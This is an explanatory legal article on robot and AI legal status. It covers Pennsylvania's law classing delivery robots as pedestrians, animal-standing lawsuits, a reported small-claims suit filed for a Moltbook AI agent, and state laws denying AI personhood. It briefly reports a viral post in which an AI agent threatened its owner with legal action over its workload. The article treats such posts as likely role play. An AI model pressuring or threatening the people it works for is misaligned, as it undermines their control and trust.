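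The US Supreme Court has ruled both for and against people convicted after refusing to move. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1965), it reversed a civil rights leader's conviction, partly because the ordinance, read literally, let people stand on a pavement only at the whim of the police. In *Colten v. Kentucky* (1972), it upheld the disorderly conduct conviction of a man who refused to leave a roadside where officers were ticketing his friend. A prosecutor would point out that Marvin could have made the same protest standing next to the robot.

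English police would more likely use section 137 of the Highways Act 1980, which makes it an offence to obstruct a highway wilfully without lawful authority or excuse. In *DPP v Ziegler* (2021), the UK Supreme Court restored the acquittals of protesters who had blocked a road to a London arms fair for over an hour. It held that even deliberate obstruction can have a lawful excuse if a conviction would disproportionately interfere with the right to protest. Delaying one lunch delivery by 15 minutes is less disruptive, so it should be easier to excuse.

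### What Act 106 changed

After her arrest, Marvin learned that Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians. She told CNN that until then she had assumed her rights outranked the robot's, and they do, even under that law.

Act 106 of 2020 amended the definition of "pedestrian" in Pennsylvania's Vehicle Code. According to the state transportation department's bulletin *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), a pedestrian is now an individual on foot, an individual with a mobility-related disability using a wheelchair or similar device, or a personal delivery device. A personal delivery device is a machine made for carrying goods that can drive itself or be controlled remotely, and that weighs no more than 550 pounds empty.

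The legislature used the word "individual" for the two human categories but not for the robot. It also did not change the Vehicle Code's separate definition of "person", which covers human beings and organizations such as companies.

Pennsylvania generally bans motor vehicles from sidewalks and requires owners to register them. Section 8522 of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes therefore states that a delivery robot is not a vehicle, and defining the robot as a pedestrian gives it a set of traffic rules to follow instead. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Special Vehicles and Pedestrians*, a driver who fails to yield to a pedestrian at a crosswalk without working signals faces a $50 fine, and this rule now covers robots too.

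Section 8516, which Counsel Stack publishes in full, requires the company and its staff to make the robot yield to, or safely go round, all pedestrians and cyclists. So when Marvin stood in front of a robot, they had to make it wait or find another way past her. The rule decides who goes first when both are trying to get somewhere, but it doesn't entitle anyone to pin a robot in place, just as right of way at a crosswalk doesn't entitle a pedestrian to stand there indefinitely.

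The robot's operator, not the robot, is penalized for breaking these rules. Under section 8521 of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, an authorized company pays a fine of $25 to $1,000. Anyone who operates a robot without authorization pays at least $500. The company must carry $100,000 of liability insurance for each incident. Section 8518 requires its robots to display its name, an identification number and a telephone number for complaints. The staff who control or monitor the robots need a driving licence.

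PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* loosely summarizes the law when it tells companies that robots "are afforded the same rights" as pedestrians. The Vehicle Code's rule on bicycles is a better guide to how such rights work. It gives a driver's rights to the person riding a bicycle on a road, not to the bicycle. Similarly, the company holds the rights that apply to its delivery robot.

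### Virginia's stronger wording

Virginia's law is harder to read that way because it gives rights to the device directly. On a pavement or crosswalk, a robot has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian under the same circumstance", according to the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*. Virginia was the first state to pass a delivery robot law, in 2017.

Even so, the statutory context limits what those words can mean. They appear in a chapter on traffic regulation in the motor vehicle title, and they apply only where a robot is on a pavement or crosswalk. The responsibilities can't literally be the robot's, because it has no money to pay a fine. The same section requires the operator to buy insurance and makes anyone who uses a robot to commit a crime criminally liable.

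Even if a Virginia court gave a robot all the rights of a human pedestrian, it would struggle to find one that Marvin had violated. Traffic law doesn't generally make one pedestrian step aside for another. Blocking someone's path also isn't false imprisonment if they can turn back, and a robot can reverse. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), a man was stopped from walking along a part of Hammersmith Bridge's footway that a company had fenced off for spectators at a boat race. An English court ruled against him because he was free to leave the way he came. American courts apply much the same rule.

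Florida and other states have similar laws, which tend to let robots use pavements but impose duties on their operators. Florida, for instance, requires $100,000 of insurance and someone to control or monitor the robot, according to the Florida Senate.

### Can a "pedestrian" sue, or be assaulted?

Nothing in Act 106 lets a robot sue. Section 8519 bars operators and cargo owners from suing state agencies and municipalities over damaged property, but it doesn't bar suits by robots, presumably because legislators didn't think a robot might sue.

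Kicking a robot is not currently assault, though FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* raises the possibility that it might one day be. The amended definition of "pedestrian" belongs to the Vehicle Code, while assault is in the Crimes Code, which requires bodily injury to "another", meaning another person. Damage to a robot therefore doesn't qualify, even though a bent axle is arguably an impaired physical condition, which is part of how the code defines bodily injury. Philadelphia's police treat such damage as possible criminal mischief, a property offence.

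Discrimination law doesn't help the robot either, since being a pedestrian is not a protected characteristic, even for humans.

Classifying a robot as a pedestrian gives it little of the legal protection a human courier has. If Marvin had repeatedly stepped in front of a man carrying lunches and followed him when he tried to get away, police could have considered a harassment charge. Section 2709 of the Crimes Code covers following "the other person" in public with intent to harass, annoy or alarm them. A robot isn't a person and can't feel annoyed, so police couldn't bring that charge, at least on the robot's behalf.

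The citation for disorderly conduct probably did not depend on the robot's status. The offence concerns the public, and officers could have cited Marvin for it, rightly or wrongly, if she had blocked a trolley of parcels. According to the Italian account, police cited her for interrupting a commercial activity, which blocking a trolley would also have done.

Act 106 could also matter because it makes the robot's presence on the pavement lawful, but only if the operator has the state's authorization under section 8512. Avride makes and runs the robots for Uber Eats. PennDOT authorized it to operate in Philadelphia on 5 September 2025. An authorization lasts one year, so Avride would have had to renew it less than six weeks before the arrest. There is no sign that it failed to renew. If it had, Marvin could have asked why police ordered her to make way for a robot that was there illegally.

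### The price of 15 minutes

There is no known report of a civil suit against Marvin. Avride would have to prove a tort before it could recover for loss of use, which is only a way of measuring damages. Trespass to chattels normally requires physical contact with the property or taking it from its possessor. Marvin touched nothing, which makes this case different from one in which someone places a traffic cone on a robotaxi.

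A claim for interference with contract looks more promising. In Pennsylvania, the plaintiff must show that it had a contract with someone else, that the defendant acted with the purpose of harming that relationship and without privilege or justification, and that actual loss followed. Avride presumably has a contract with Uber, and Uber has one with the customer. Marvin knows that someone is waiting for lunch, and she delays the delivery to make her point.

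But the classic case involves persuading or forcing someone to break a contract. If the app gave only an estimated time, a delivery that arrives 15 minutes late may not breach the contract. Marvin would also argue that her protest was justified. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that shopkeepers could not recover the business they lost through a peaceful civil rights boycott. That precedent helps her less than it might seem to, because she physically stopped the goods, while the boycotters persuaded customers to stay away.

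Avride could also try suing for public nuisance, the tort of unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as using a pavement. The pedestrian label might help, because the company could argue that its robots share the public's right of passage. It would still need to show a special loss, different in kind from the inconvenience to everyone else.

The loss would be tiny. Avride's robots work from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. in Philadelphia, according to Fox News. Avride's revenue per robot isn't public, but its rival Serve took in roughly $7.40 a day per robot, by the estimate used earlier for the smashed robot. Spread over Avride's 12-hour day, that is about 62 cents an hour, or 15 cents for a 15-minute delay.

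A delay during the lunchtime rush might cost the operator more. If the robot earns $6 a delivery and completes one every half hour, losing fifteen minutes costs $3. If the customer also rejects a cold $30 lunch, the operator might have to refund it and lose the $6 fee, which brings the total to $39, probably less than the fee for filing the lawsuit.

An injunction, a court order to stop, would help the company more than damages, because Marvin has said publicly that she will carry on and a court can punish someone who disobeys its order. The company would still need a valid claim. Under *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests outside an abortion clinic, an injunction against protesters must also burden no more speech than necessary. An order not to stand directly in front of a moving robot might meet that standard, but an order to stay away from every robot in Philadelphia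 almost certainly would not.

### Who should have the pavement?

Act 106 passed mainly with Republican votes and became law without the governor's signature. Democrats called it a job killer, and unions, pedestrian groups and accessibility advocates opposed it, according to Pittsburgh City Paper. Amazon and FedEx had pushed for similar laws across the country.

Supporters made reasonable arguments for the robots. Kopko (2020), in *Testimony of Mark C. Kopko*, told legislators on PennDOT's behalf that robots could reduce human contact and support strained supply chains during the pandemic. Others promised quicker deliveries and fewer vans idling in traffic, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Crowbar attacks, kid mischief, dog pee* (2022) that the operator Coco also helped cities by telling them about obstacles and broken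 pavements its robots came across. Uber Eats customers can opt out of robot deliveries, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026).

People who use the pavement cannot opt out of sharing it with robots. In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman (2019) describes crossing a four-lane street in Pittsburgh in her power wheelchair while a Starship robot sat motionless on the dropped kerb at the far side. The light turned green for traffic while she was still in the road, and she had to force her wheelchair up the full kerb, which was painful and could have left her stuck halfway. After she complained, Starship discussed software changes with her, and the robots returned four days later under closer human supervision.

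Pennsylvania passed Act 106 the following year, which defines both wheelchair users and robots as pedestrians. The duty to yield does not clearly cover what happened to Ackerman, because a robot that stops for everyone can still block a dropped kerb. Virginia forbids robots to block public rights-of-way, and a 2026 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would forbid them to interfere unreasonably with pedestrians. Pennsylvania's Section 8516 contains neither rule. For someone who depends on the dropped kerb, this gap matters more than whether the law calls the robot a pedestrian.

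Blocking a robot can be useful. When a cyclist was hurt in a collision with an Avride robot in Jersey City, the robot appeared to be leaving the scene until a bystander stopped it, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. Any law against obstructing robots would need an exception for cases like this.

It is hard to tell how common such problems are. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a Chicago petition against the robots, "No Sidewalk Bots", had collected more than 4,300 signatures and 1,000 entries in its incident field. Those entries came from people who had found a petition opposing the robots, so they show that complaints exist but give little indication of how often problems occur per delivery.

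City officials have been more sceptical than state legislators. The National Association of City Transportation Officials wanted cities to severely restrict, if not ban, the robots. San Francisco banned them in 2017, though it later made an exception for a test. Pennsylvania's municipalities can prohibit robots only where they find a hazard, and only after consulting the operator, according to a guide to Act 106 by Jefferson, a lawyer. The loss of courier jobs, Marvin's main objection, is not that kind of hazard, so she would have to raise it with the state legislature.

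## The horse, the monkey and the whales that went to court

The closest precedents for suing on a robot's behalf, over harm to the robot itself, are lawsuits that people have brought in the names of animals. Animals are property, as robots are, but an animal should have the easier case because it plainly feels pain and cruelty laws protect it even from its owner. But a horse, a monkey, an elephant and all the world's whales have lost in American courts, though not all for the same reason.

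### A horse sues its former owner

In March 2017, Gwendolyn Vercher of Oregon gave up her starving horse after a neighbour persuaded her to call a vet. The horse was 300 pounds underweight and could barely walk. He had lice and frostbite, and he will probably lose part of his penis. Sound Equine Options, a rescue group run by Kim Mosiman, took him in. Vercher had named him Shadow, but he was called Justice in the court case.

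Vercher pleaded guilty to animal neglect. Natural Resource Report's *Oregon Court* (2022) puts her sentence at three years' probation and $4,000 in restitution. The restitution covered the horse's care only up to 6 July 2017. In May 2018 Mosiman filed a civil suit in the horse's name, with herself as his guardian, claiming the cost of his care after that date, compensation for his pain and suffering, and legal fees. His lawyers wanted at least $100,000, according to The Chronicle's *Can a horse sue for damages?*

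Mosiman probably had no good claim of her own. Neither she nor her group had owned the horse while Vercher was starving him, so they would have struggled to sue for property damage. Vercher did own him, but she was the wrongdoer, and no human had felt the horse's pain.

The suit alleged negligence per se, which lets a plaintiff rely on the defendant's breach of a statute to prove carelessness. The plaintiff must belong to the class of persons the statute protects and must have suffered the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Oregon's criminal law requires anyone in charge of an animal to provide "minimum care", including enough food and necessary veterinary treatment. Mosiman argued that this duty gave Justice a right to be free from neglect, and that anything with legally protected rights is a legal person. She said a ruling for Justice would apply only to animals covered by the welfare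 statutes. East Oregonian's *Animals lack the right to file lawsuits, Oregon Court of Appeals says* (2022) reports that Oregon's farm groups still feared activists would sue meat and dairy producers.

In *Justice v. Vercher* (2022), three judges of the Oregon Court of Appeals unanimously rejected Mosiman's argument. They held that the neglect statute limits what owners may do with a special kind of property, but gives the property no rights. Similarly, a law against demolishing historic houses doesn't give a house the right to sue. Under Oregon's common law, the judges wrote, only human beings and legal entities created by human law are persons. The legislature had defined "animal" as a category of living things, which is different from creating a legal entity.

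Oregon's courts had earlier called animals "victims" in a criminal case. The judges said that ruling concerned only one statute, which governs when several offences merge into a single conviction, and did not give animals the rights of human crime victims.

The court assumed that it could recognize a new kind of legal person under the common law, but declined to do so. It knew of no Oregon case in which a court had recognized one without relying on a statute or constitutional provision. In 2023, the Oregon Supreme Court refused to review the decision.

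### The whales and the two kinds of standing

Justice sued in a state court and lost for lack of capacity. Federal courts have an additional requirement because Article III of the US constitution limits them to "cases" and "controversies". Fletcher (2004) set out how this applies to animals in the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Cetacean Community v. Bush*. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states.

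The plaintiff was the Cetacean Community, a name that a self-appointed lawyer had given to all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. The lawyer objected to a Navy sonar that detects quiet submarines by sending loud pulses hundreds of miles through the water. He alleged that the noise damaged the animals' tissue and disrupted their feeding and mating. He asked the court to make the government review the sonar's wartime use under environmental laws and to ban that use until the review was done, but he didn't ask for money.

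Fletcher separated the constitutional question of whether the plaintiff has suffered the kind of injury that standing requires from the statutory question of whether Congress has given this particular plaintiff a right to sue. Congress can pass a law to help a plaintiff who fails only on the statutory question, but it can't help one who fails on the constitutional question.

Fletcher found nothing in Article III of the Constitution that restricts lawsuits to human beings. He saw no reason why Congress could not authorize a suit in an animal's name, since courts already hear cases in the names of companies, trusts, ships and infants.

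The whales lost because none of the statutes they relied on let them sue. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue to enforce it. It defines a person as an individual, a company, a government body or one of several other entities, and defines fish and wildlife separately. Fletcher concluded that animals are "the protected rather than the protectors". The whales' lawyer also argued that they could sue as an "association", but Fletcher found no evidence that they had formed one.

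In *Can We Stand for It?*, Burke (2004) argued that Congress should add an animal-suit provision to the Endangered Species Act. Congress has not done so.

A case can list an animal as a plaintiff without the court having decided that the animal has standing. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit wrote that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". Fletcher dismissed this as a rhetorical flourish. The Sierra Club and other human plaintiffs had sued alongside the bird, and a court needs only one plaintiff with standing, so nobody had argued about whether the palila had it.

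### The monkey and its next friend

In 2011, a crested macaque called Naruto allegedly took several photographs of himself in an Indonesian reserve with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published them in a book that named him and his company as the copyright owners. In 2015, the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and the scientist Antje Engelhardt sued for copyright infringement as Naruto's next friends.

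In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reluctantly accepted that Naruto had constitutional standing. All three judges thought the whales' case was wrong on this point, but they couldn't overrule it. Naruto's alleged injury was economic and the whales' had been physical, but the majority held that this difference didn't matter under Article III.

Naruto then lost for the same reason as the whales. The Copyright Act does not expressly let animals sue, and the judges thought that by giving rights to an author's widow, widower and children, it implied that authors are human. *Monkey See, Monkey Do* (2018), an alert from the law firm Banner Witcoff, suggested that lawyers might extend the ruling to works made by AI. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be an author under the Act, partly because the Act refers to an author's lifespan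 and heirs.

It is unclear whether a new statute could allow a future animal like Naruto to sue. Justia Verdict's *Appeals Court Rejects PETA's Monkey Selfie Case* (2018) points out that if the judges were right about Article III, even an Act of Congress might not be enough. Judge N. Randy Smith had "grave doubts" that such a law would survive. The other two judges were less definite and wrote in a footnote that animals cannot sue "unless Congress determines otherwise". For now, Fletcher's more generous view binds federal courts in the western states.

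The judges were more troubled by who was speaking for Naruto. A next friend must show that the plaintiff can't conduct the case alone, and must have a significant relationship with the plaintiff. Engelhardt had allegedly known Naruto since his birth, but she withdrew during the appeal. PETA claimed no closer relationship with him than with any other animal. The court added that nobody can be an animal's next friend in federal court unless Congress expressly allows it.

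PETA's conduct gave the judges a reason for caution. After a discouraging hearing, PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities that protect the macaques' habitat. PETA and the defendants then asked the court to drop the appeal and vacate the lower court's ruling. Naruto was not a party to the settlement. The court ruled anyway, awarded Slater's side its legal fees for the appeal, and wondered whether Naruto might have a claim against PETA for abandoning him.

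Smith would have ended the case once it was clear that Naruto had no proper next friend. A judgment normally stops a plaintiff from bringing the same claim again, so an unsuitable volunteer who loses can permanently prevent the real plaintiff from suing. The majority thought that competent lawyers had protected Naruto's interests well enough for the court to decide his claim.

### Happy the elephant

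The best-known attempt to win rights for an animal began in 2018, when the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, asked a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus for Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for decades. Habeas corpus makes a captor justify holding someone. The group wanted Happy moved to a sanctuary and did not seek damages. Its experts described elephants as self-aware, empathetic and able to solve problems. The writ comes from the common law, so the group could ask judges to extend it without a new statute.

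New York's highest court refused the petition by five votes to two. DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* that the writ of habeas corpus protects humans because they are human, and that an animal's intelligence or autonomy does not decide whether it can use the writ. She tied legal personality to the ability to bear duties, which animals lack. She also feared a flood of petitions against farmers, pet owners and laboratories, with no clear standard for which species qualified, and said the legislature should deal with the question.

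Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, said it was irrelevant whether Happy is a "person". Courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law still treated them as property, so being property did not rule out its use. He thought a court should weigh Happy's interest in liberty against the zoo's interest in keeping her. He also rejected the argument about duties, because humans can give rights to a creature that cannot give any in return. Judge Jenny Rivera also dissented, calling Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society", E&E News reported.

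The majority called the comparison with slavery "odious". One weakness is that enslaved people were human beings whom the law had wrongly classed as property, so freeing them did not require judges to extend human rights to another species. But Wilson's history shows that judges sometimes changed the law on personal liberty before legislatures did.

Neither side's reasoning would help an AI system much. Under the majority's view, even an AI system far more intelligent than an elephant would lose. Wilson quoted the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's question about animals, "Can they suffer?", and answered that they can, but nobody can yet say the same of a machine with confidence.

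Other courts have mostly reached the same result as the New York majority. In January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court refused habeas corpus to five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. An exception came in 2016, when a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted the writ to a chimpanzee called Cecilia, who moved to a sanctuary in Brazil.

### A smashed robot in the horse's place

These cases suggest that a non-human plaintiff needs four things: an injury of its own, a law that gives it a claim, the capacity to sue, and a human to represent it. Suppose someone sues in the name of the delivery robot that a man stamped on in Los Angeles.

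The damage is concrete and the man caused it, but it is hard to show that the injury is the robot's own. Oregon's legislature has recognized animals as sentient beings that can feel pain, stress and fear. No comparable law covers machines, and there is no settled evidence that any AI system suffers. Stamping on the robot may not even harm the AI system that controls it, because an operator with a copy of the software can install it in another robot the same day.

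Naruto's alleged injury was lost money, which shows that an injury need not involve suffering. But a robot can lose money only if it can legally own money, and the law would first have to treat it as a person.

The robot would also need a legal claim. The whales and the monkey relied on rights that Congress had created, so they needed Congress's permission to sue. Trespass to chattels and conversion come from the common law, but they protect whoever owns or possesses the property, and the robot doesn't own itself. Battery, the tort of harmful or offensive contact, protects people.

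Mosiman tried to get around this problem by relying on the neglect statute, but the robot has no similar statute to rely on. California's vandalism law applies only to property that is "not his or her own", so an operator can smash its own robot without committing vandalism, whereas Vercher committed a crime by starving her own horse. Some people have proposed outlawing cruelty to robots, but the Oregon ruling suggests that such a law would give humans a new duty without giving the robot a claim.

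A robot is in the same position as the horse on capacity to sue, because neither is a human being or an entity created by law. Building a robot creates a product rather than a legal entity, and the same is true of an AI agent that exists only online. An operator could set up a company to own a single robot, but that company would be suing over its own property, which companies can already do.

Finding a representative for an AI system would also be difficult. The Oregon judges thought it reasonable to presume that a neglected horse wants proper care, but not that he wants to sue his former owner for damages. They saw his new name, Justice, as a sign of how people might use him for their own goals. Unlike a horse, some AI systems can state in clear English that they want to sue. But a court would have good reason to be wary of such a statement, because the developer trained the system, the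 user can tell it what to write, and another copy of it might write the opposite.

The robot's operator knows it best but wants the money for itself. A campaign group would struggle to show a significant relationship with one particular robot, as PETA did with the monkey. Oregon has no procedure for appointing a guardian for an animal, and the trial judge in the horse's case awarded Vercher legal fees because naming Mosiman as guardian had no reasonable basis. Anyone who volunteered to act as a robot's guardian would risk a similar order.

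### Companies, ships and rivers

PETA argued that if companies can sue for copyright infringement, a monkey should be able to as well. Companies do show that a legal person doesn't have to feel anything. The Ninth Circuit answered that humans form and own companies, but that is a poor way to distinguish companies from robots, which humans also make and own. DiFiore gave a better answer, that people act through companies and companies bear duties in exchange for their rights. Unlike a delivery robot, a company has directors who can settle a lawsuit and assets that can pay for a lost one.

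Someone has to set these arrangements in advance because they affect strangers. A man sued by a company needs to know who can sign a settlement, whether that settlement will stop a second lawsuit, and who will pay his costs if he wins. Legislatures once answered such questions in a separate charter for each company, and now answer them in general statutes under which people register companies. A judge deciding one dispute between a horse and its former owner can't easily write rules for every later case.

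Ships acquired their status through centuries of practice in admiralty courts, which often seized a ship because its owner was abroad and it was the only asset within reach. The US constitution gave federal courts power over maritime cases, so American judges inherited an established system. Ships have occasionally appeared as claimants. Fletcher cites a 1954 case in which the court discussed a counterclaim by a ship as the "injured party" in a collision, though any money would ordinarily benefit its owner. Courts have less reason to invent something similar for delivery robots. Pennsylvania's robots carry their operator's name, so an injured pedestrian knows whom to sue.

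Long practice also explains why a ruined Indian temple could claim a stolen bronze statue in an English court. In *Bumper Development v Commissioner of Police* (1991), the Court of Appeal accepted the temple as a party because Indian law, based on old religious custom, recognized it as a legal person. A human representative conducted the case on its behalf.

Rivers are the most recent example. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with the Māori people who live along it. Two people act for the river, one nominated by Māori tribes and one by the government. The statute also set up a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health and preserved existing private property rights. Nobody had to show that the river could suffer, because parliament was settling a long dispute between people.

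Also in 2017, the High Court of Uttarakhand in India tried to do the same without legislation, declaring the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and naming state officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, asking among other things whether those officials would have to pay for flood damage. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

Courts can sometimes recognize the rights of natural features without new legislation. In 2016, Colombia's Constitutional Court recognized the Atrato River as having rights and ordered the government and local communities to choose guardians for it. But the court relied on the country's constitution, which has extensive provisions on the environment and the rights of ethnic communities. Passing a law doesn't always secure such rights either. Voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie rights in 2019, but a federal judge struck the measure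 down a year later because it was too vague.

A legislature could also help a non-human without making it a person. The Oregon judges suggested a law that lets a human sue on an animal's behalf for specified damages. This would have helped Justice because his owner was the one who had harmed him, so someone else needed to be able to sue. A robot's owner can already sue a stranger who smashes it, so a similar law for robots would matter mainly when the owner causes the damage.

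## The AI agent's small-claims suit and laws that deny AI personhood

In February 2026, somebody apparently tried to sue in North Carolina on behalf of an AI agent, as Kim Mosiman had tried to do for a horse. News reports described the agent as the plaintiff and a human as its next friend. They linked the agent to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans are supposed only to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had launched it a few days earlier.

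### A $100 claim with no court record

VnExpress' *Moltbook* dates the filing to 1 February, in Orange County, and describes the defendant as the operator. According to Kenh14's *Một AI khởi kiện con người ra tòa*, the claim was for $100 and concerned unpaid work on a joint project, along with harsh treatment and mental harm. Neither of these Vietnamese outlets names the defendant or the next friend. VnExpress relied on a website called TechEduByte, and no court record has turned up. (1 February was a Sunday, so if the date is right, the next friend probably filed online.)

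A $100 claim would normally go to small claims court, where magistrates decide disputes over up to $10,000, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *A Citizen’s Guide to Small Claims Court*. They usually hear a case within a month. No report of a hearing, dismissal or payment has turned up.

Some accounts may have merged the suit with a joke. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* says an agent "filed a lawsuit" for emotional distress and unpaid overtime, but then describes a viral Moltbook post. The post threatened the agent's owner with legal action for making it debug code around the clock and calling its code "verbose".

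Meanwhile, people were betting on the prediction market Polymarket about whether such a suit would be filed. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reports that the price of a "Yes" share, which pays $1 if the event occurs, rose from 19 to 45 cents in a single day. Under the rules, which the data site Struct reproduces, "Yes" would win if someone filed a suit in an American court by 28 February with a Moltbook agent as plaintiff, even if a judge dismissed it. Bettors traded about $663,000, and the last trades priced "Yes" at 99.9 cents, so they were almost certain that a filing had qualified. Their confidence is some evidence that the suit existed, but not that it had merit.

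The market also gave people a reason to file. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at 19 cents would have spent $190 and stood to collect $1,000. A small claim in North Carolina costs $96 to file, plus $30 if the sheriff delivers the papers, so the profit would have been $684. Traders noticed this at the time. There is no evidence that whoever filed in Orange County had placed a bet, but they had little else to gain from spending up to $126 to claim $100.

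Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* called the case a stunt because an agent has no legal personhood. That doesn't quite follow, since a person can sincerely file a claim that is bound to fail. The article is more persuasive when it describes how people use the Moltbook site, giving their agents personas and hoping for rebellious behaviour they can screenshot and share. The dispute may not even have started with an agent. Fortune (2026) reported a finding by the security company Wiz that outsiders could obtain credentials and pose as any agent on the site.

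### Who signs, pays and collects?

North Carolina requires the party or its attorney to sign a small-claims complaint. The signature lets a court penalize the signer for a baseless claim. An AI agent can put a name on the form, but in practice the court would have to hold the agent's next friend responsible. A human would also have to pay the filing fee, since the agent has no money of its own.

A judgment is meant to settle a dispute for good. If the defendant won, he would want to know that nobody could sue him again over the same work. But the agent's operator could copy the software and run it under another name, and it is unclear whether the judgment would bind the copy. The defendant would also have to recover his costs from the next friend.

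If the agent won, the $100 would go to whoever controls its accounts. If the defendant owns the agent as well as operating it, he could be paying himself.

Another problem with the wage claim is that North Carolina's wage law protects an "individual" employed by someone else, and courts usually take that word to mean a human being. A plaintiff without an employment contract can sometimes recover the value of work done expecting payment, but the person who paid for the agent's computing time can more plausibly claim to have provided that value than the agent can.

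These difficulties disappear when the human is the plaintiff. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) describes a suit filed that November in Oconee County, South Carolina. Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops, had given Meta's Muse agent access to his business's Facebook pages. Meta locked the pages, suspecting that the agent was a hacker. Thomas says the agent, which he calls Baby Mia, then prepared and filed the whole lawsuit, contacted his senator, and faxed the White House. He claims he lost at least $25,000 of work and wants $75,000.

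Thomas told Koebler that Baby Mia should have "a right to be heard", but his claim doesn't depend on that. The lost business was his, and any award would go to him. He may still lose, for instance if Meta's terms allowed it to lock the pages, but a court can decide that without ruling on whether Baby Mia is a legal person.

### A guardian for four chatbots

In March 2026, Seth Brunell asked a Vermont judge for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from changing its language model. He said he had identified four autonomous entities in the software, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the changes would harm or destroy them. He described himself as their guardian.

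In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court refused the request the same day. Brunell had no legal relationship with the entities and wasn't a lawyer, and people generally cannot bring someone else's claim. Richardson added that the request assumed that the entities were autonomous and had free will, that their rights outweighed OpenAI's right to control its software, and that they could appoint Brunell to represent them.

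Brunell also claimed that the changes would disrupt his income. Richardson accepted that this complaint was Brunell's own, but it did not justify an emergency order because money could compensate him for a financial loss later. Richardson said he would schedule a fuller hearing once Brunell had formally served OpenAI with the papers. No later ruling has been found.

The decision is only a trial judge's preliminary ruling. The judge did not decide whether the four entities exist, and he did not have to, because a guardian with no authority to speak for them would fail either way.

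### Can software prove emotional distress?

Even if a North Carolina court overlooked all this and heard the Moltbook agent's claim, the agent would have to prove intentional infliction of emotional distress. This requires showing that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that he intended to cause severe emotional distress or was reckless about causing it, and that he did cause it. The state's Supreme Court described this tort in *Dickens v. Puryear* (1981), where the plaintiff said his attackers had beaten him, threatened to castrate him, and told him to leave the state or die.

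The complaints in the viral post would fail the outrageousness test even if a human employee had made them. In *Hogan v. Forsyth Country Club* (1986), a North Carolina appeal court held that a chef's conduct was not outrageous enough when he screamed at a colleague, called her names and threw menus at her. Calling someone's code verbose is much milder.

Intent is also hard to show. A man who believes that his software feels nothing doesn't intend to distress it by giving it more work. He might be reckless if he ignored good evidence that it could suffer, but there is no settled evidence of that kind. North Carolina also allows claims for negligently inflicted distress, but the distress must have been reasonably foreseeable, which raises the same difficulty.

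Proving distress is the largest obstacle. In *Johnson v. Ruark Obstetrics* (1990), the North Carolina Supreme Court defined severe emotional distress as a severe and disabling condition that trained professionals generally recognize and can diagnose, such as chronic depression or a phobia. No profession has an accepted way to diagnose such a condition in software. A vet could weigh Justice the horse and examine his frostbite, but the Moltbook agent's lawyer would have little evidence except text. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of overworked employees and rebellious robots, so they can produce a convincing complaint whether or not they feel anything. The Express Tribune reports that many experts explain Moltbook's angrier posts as this kind of role play.

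An AI system has an unusual advantage in proving causation, because an expert could run the same model with and without the alleged mistreatment and compare the results. This might show that the defendant's conduct changed what the model wrote, but it would not show that the model suffered.

Making the agent a legal person would let it sue, but it still couldn't prove emotional distress. Kenh14 mentions the argument that the law already recognizes the interests of companies, which have no emotions either. But American courts generally don't let companies recover for emotional distress, because they can't feel it.

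### Three states that have ruled out AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. Under section 5-346 of the Idaho Code, in force since July 2022, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota's general definition of "person", amended in 2023, covers individuals, organizations and government bodies, and "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object".

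Under Utah's law, which took effect in May 2024, a governmental entity may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or anything else on a list that includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Lists like this suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rivers and animals as about software.

The three laws don't need to mention lawsuits or property, because something that is not a legal person ordinarily cannot sue in its own name, own anything or hold office. A complaint like the one from Orange County should therefore fail at once in Idaho, whoever signs it as next friend, but it would very probably fail in North Carolina too. The laws mainly change who could decide otherwise. The Oregon judges in the horse's case assumed that they had the power to recognize a new kind of legal person. An Idaho judge lacks that power, at least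 for AI, and an Idaho city could not make AI a legal person by local vote, as Toledo tried to do for Lake Erie. The state's legislature can still repeal the law.

Laws that deny AI personhood don't change an owner's rights, so the operator of a delivery robot smashed in Salt Lake City can still sue for conversion. The laws also don't prevent special protection for robots. All three states have animal cruelty laws even though animals there are not legal persons.

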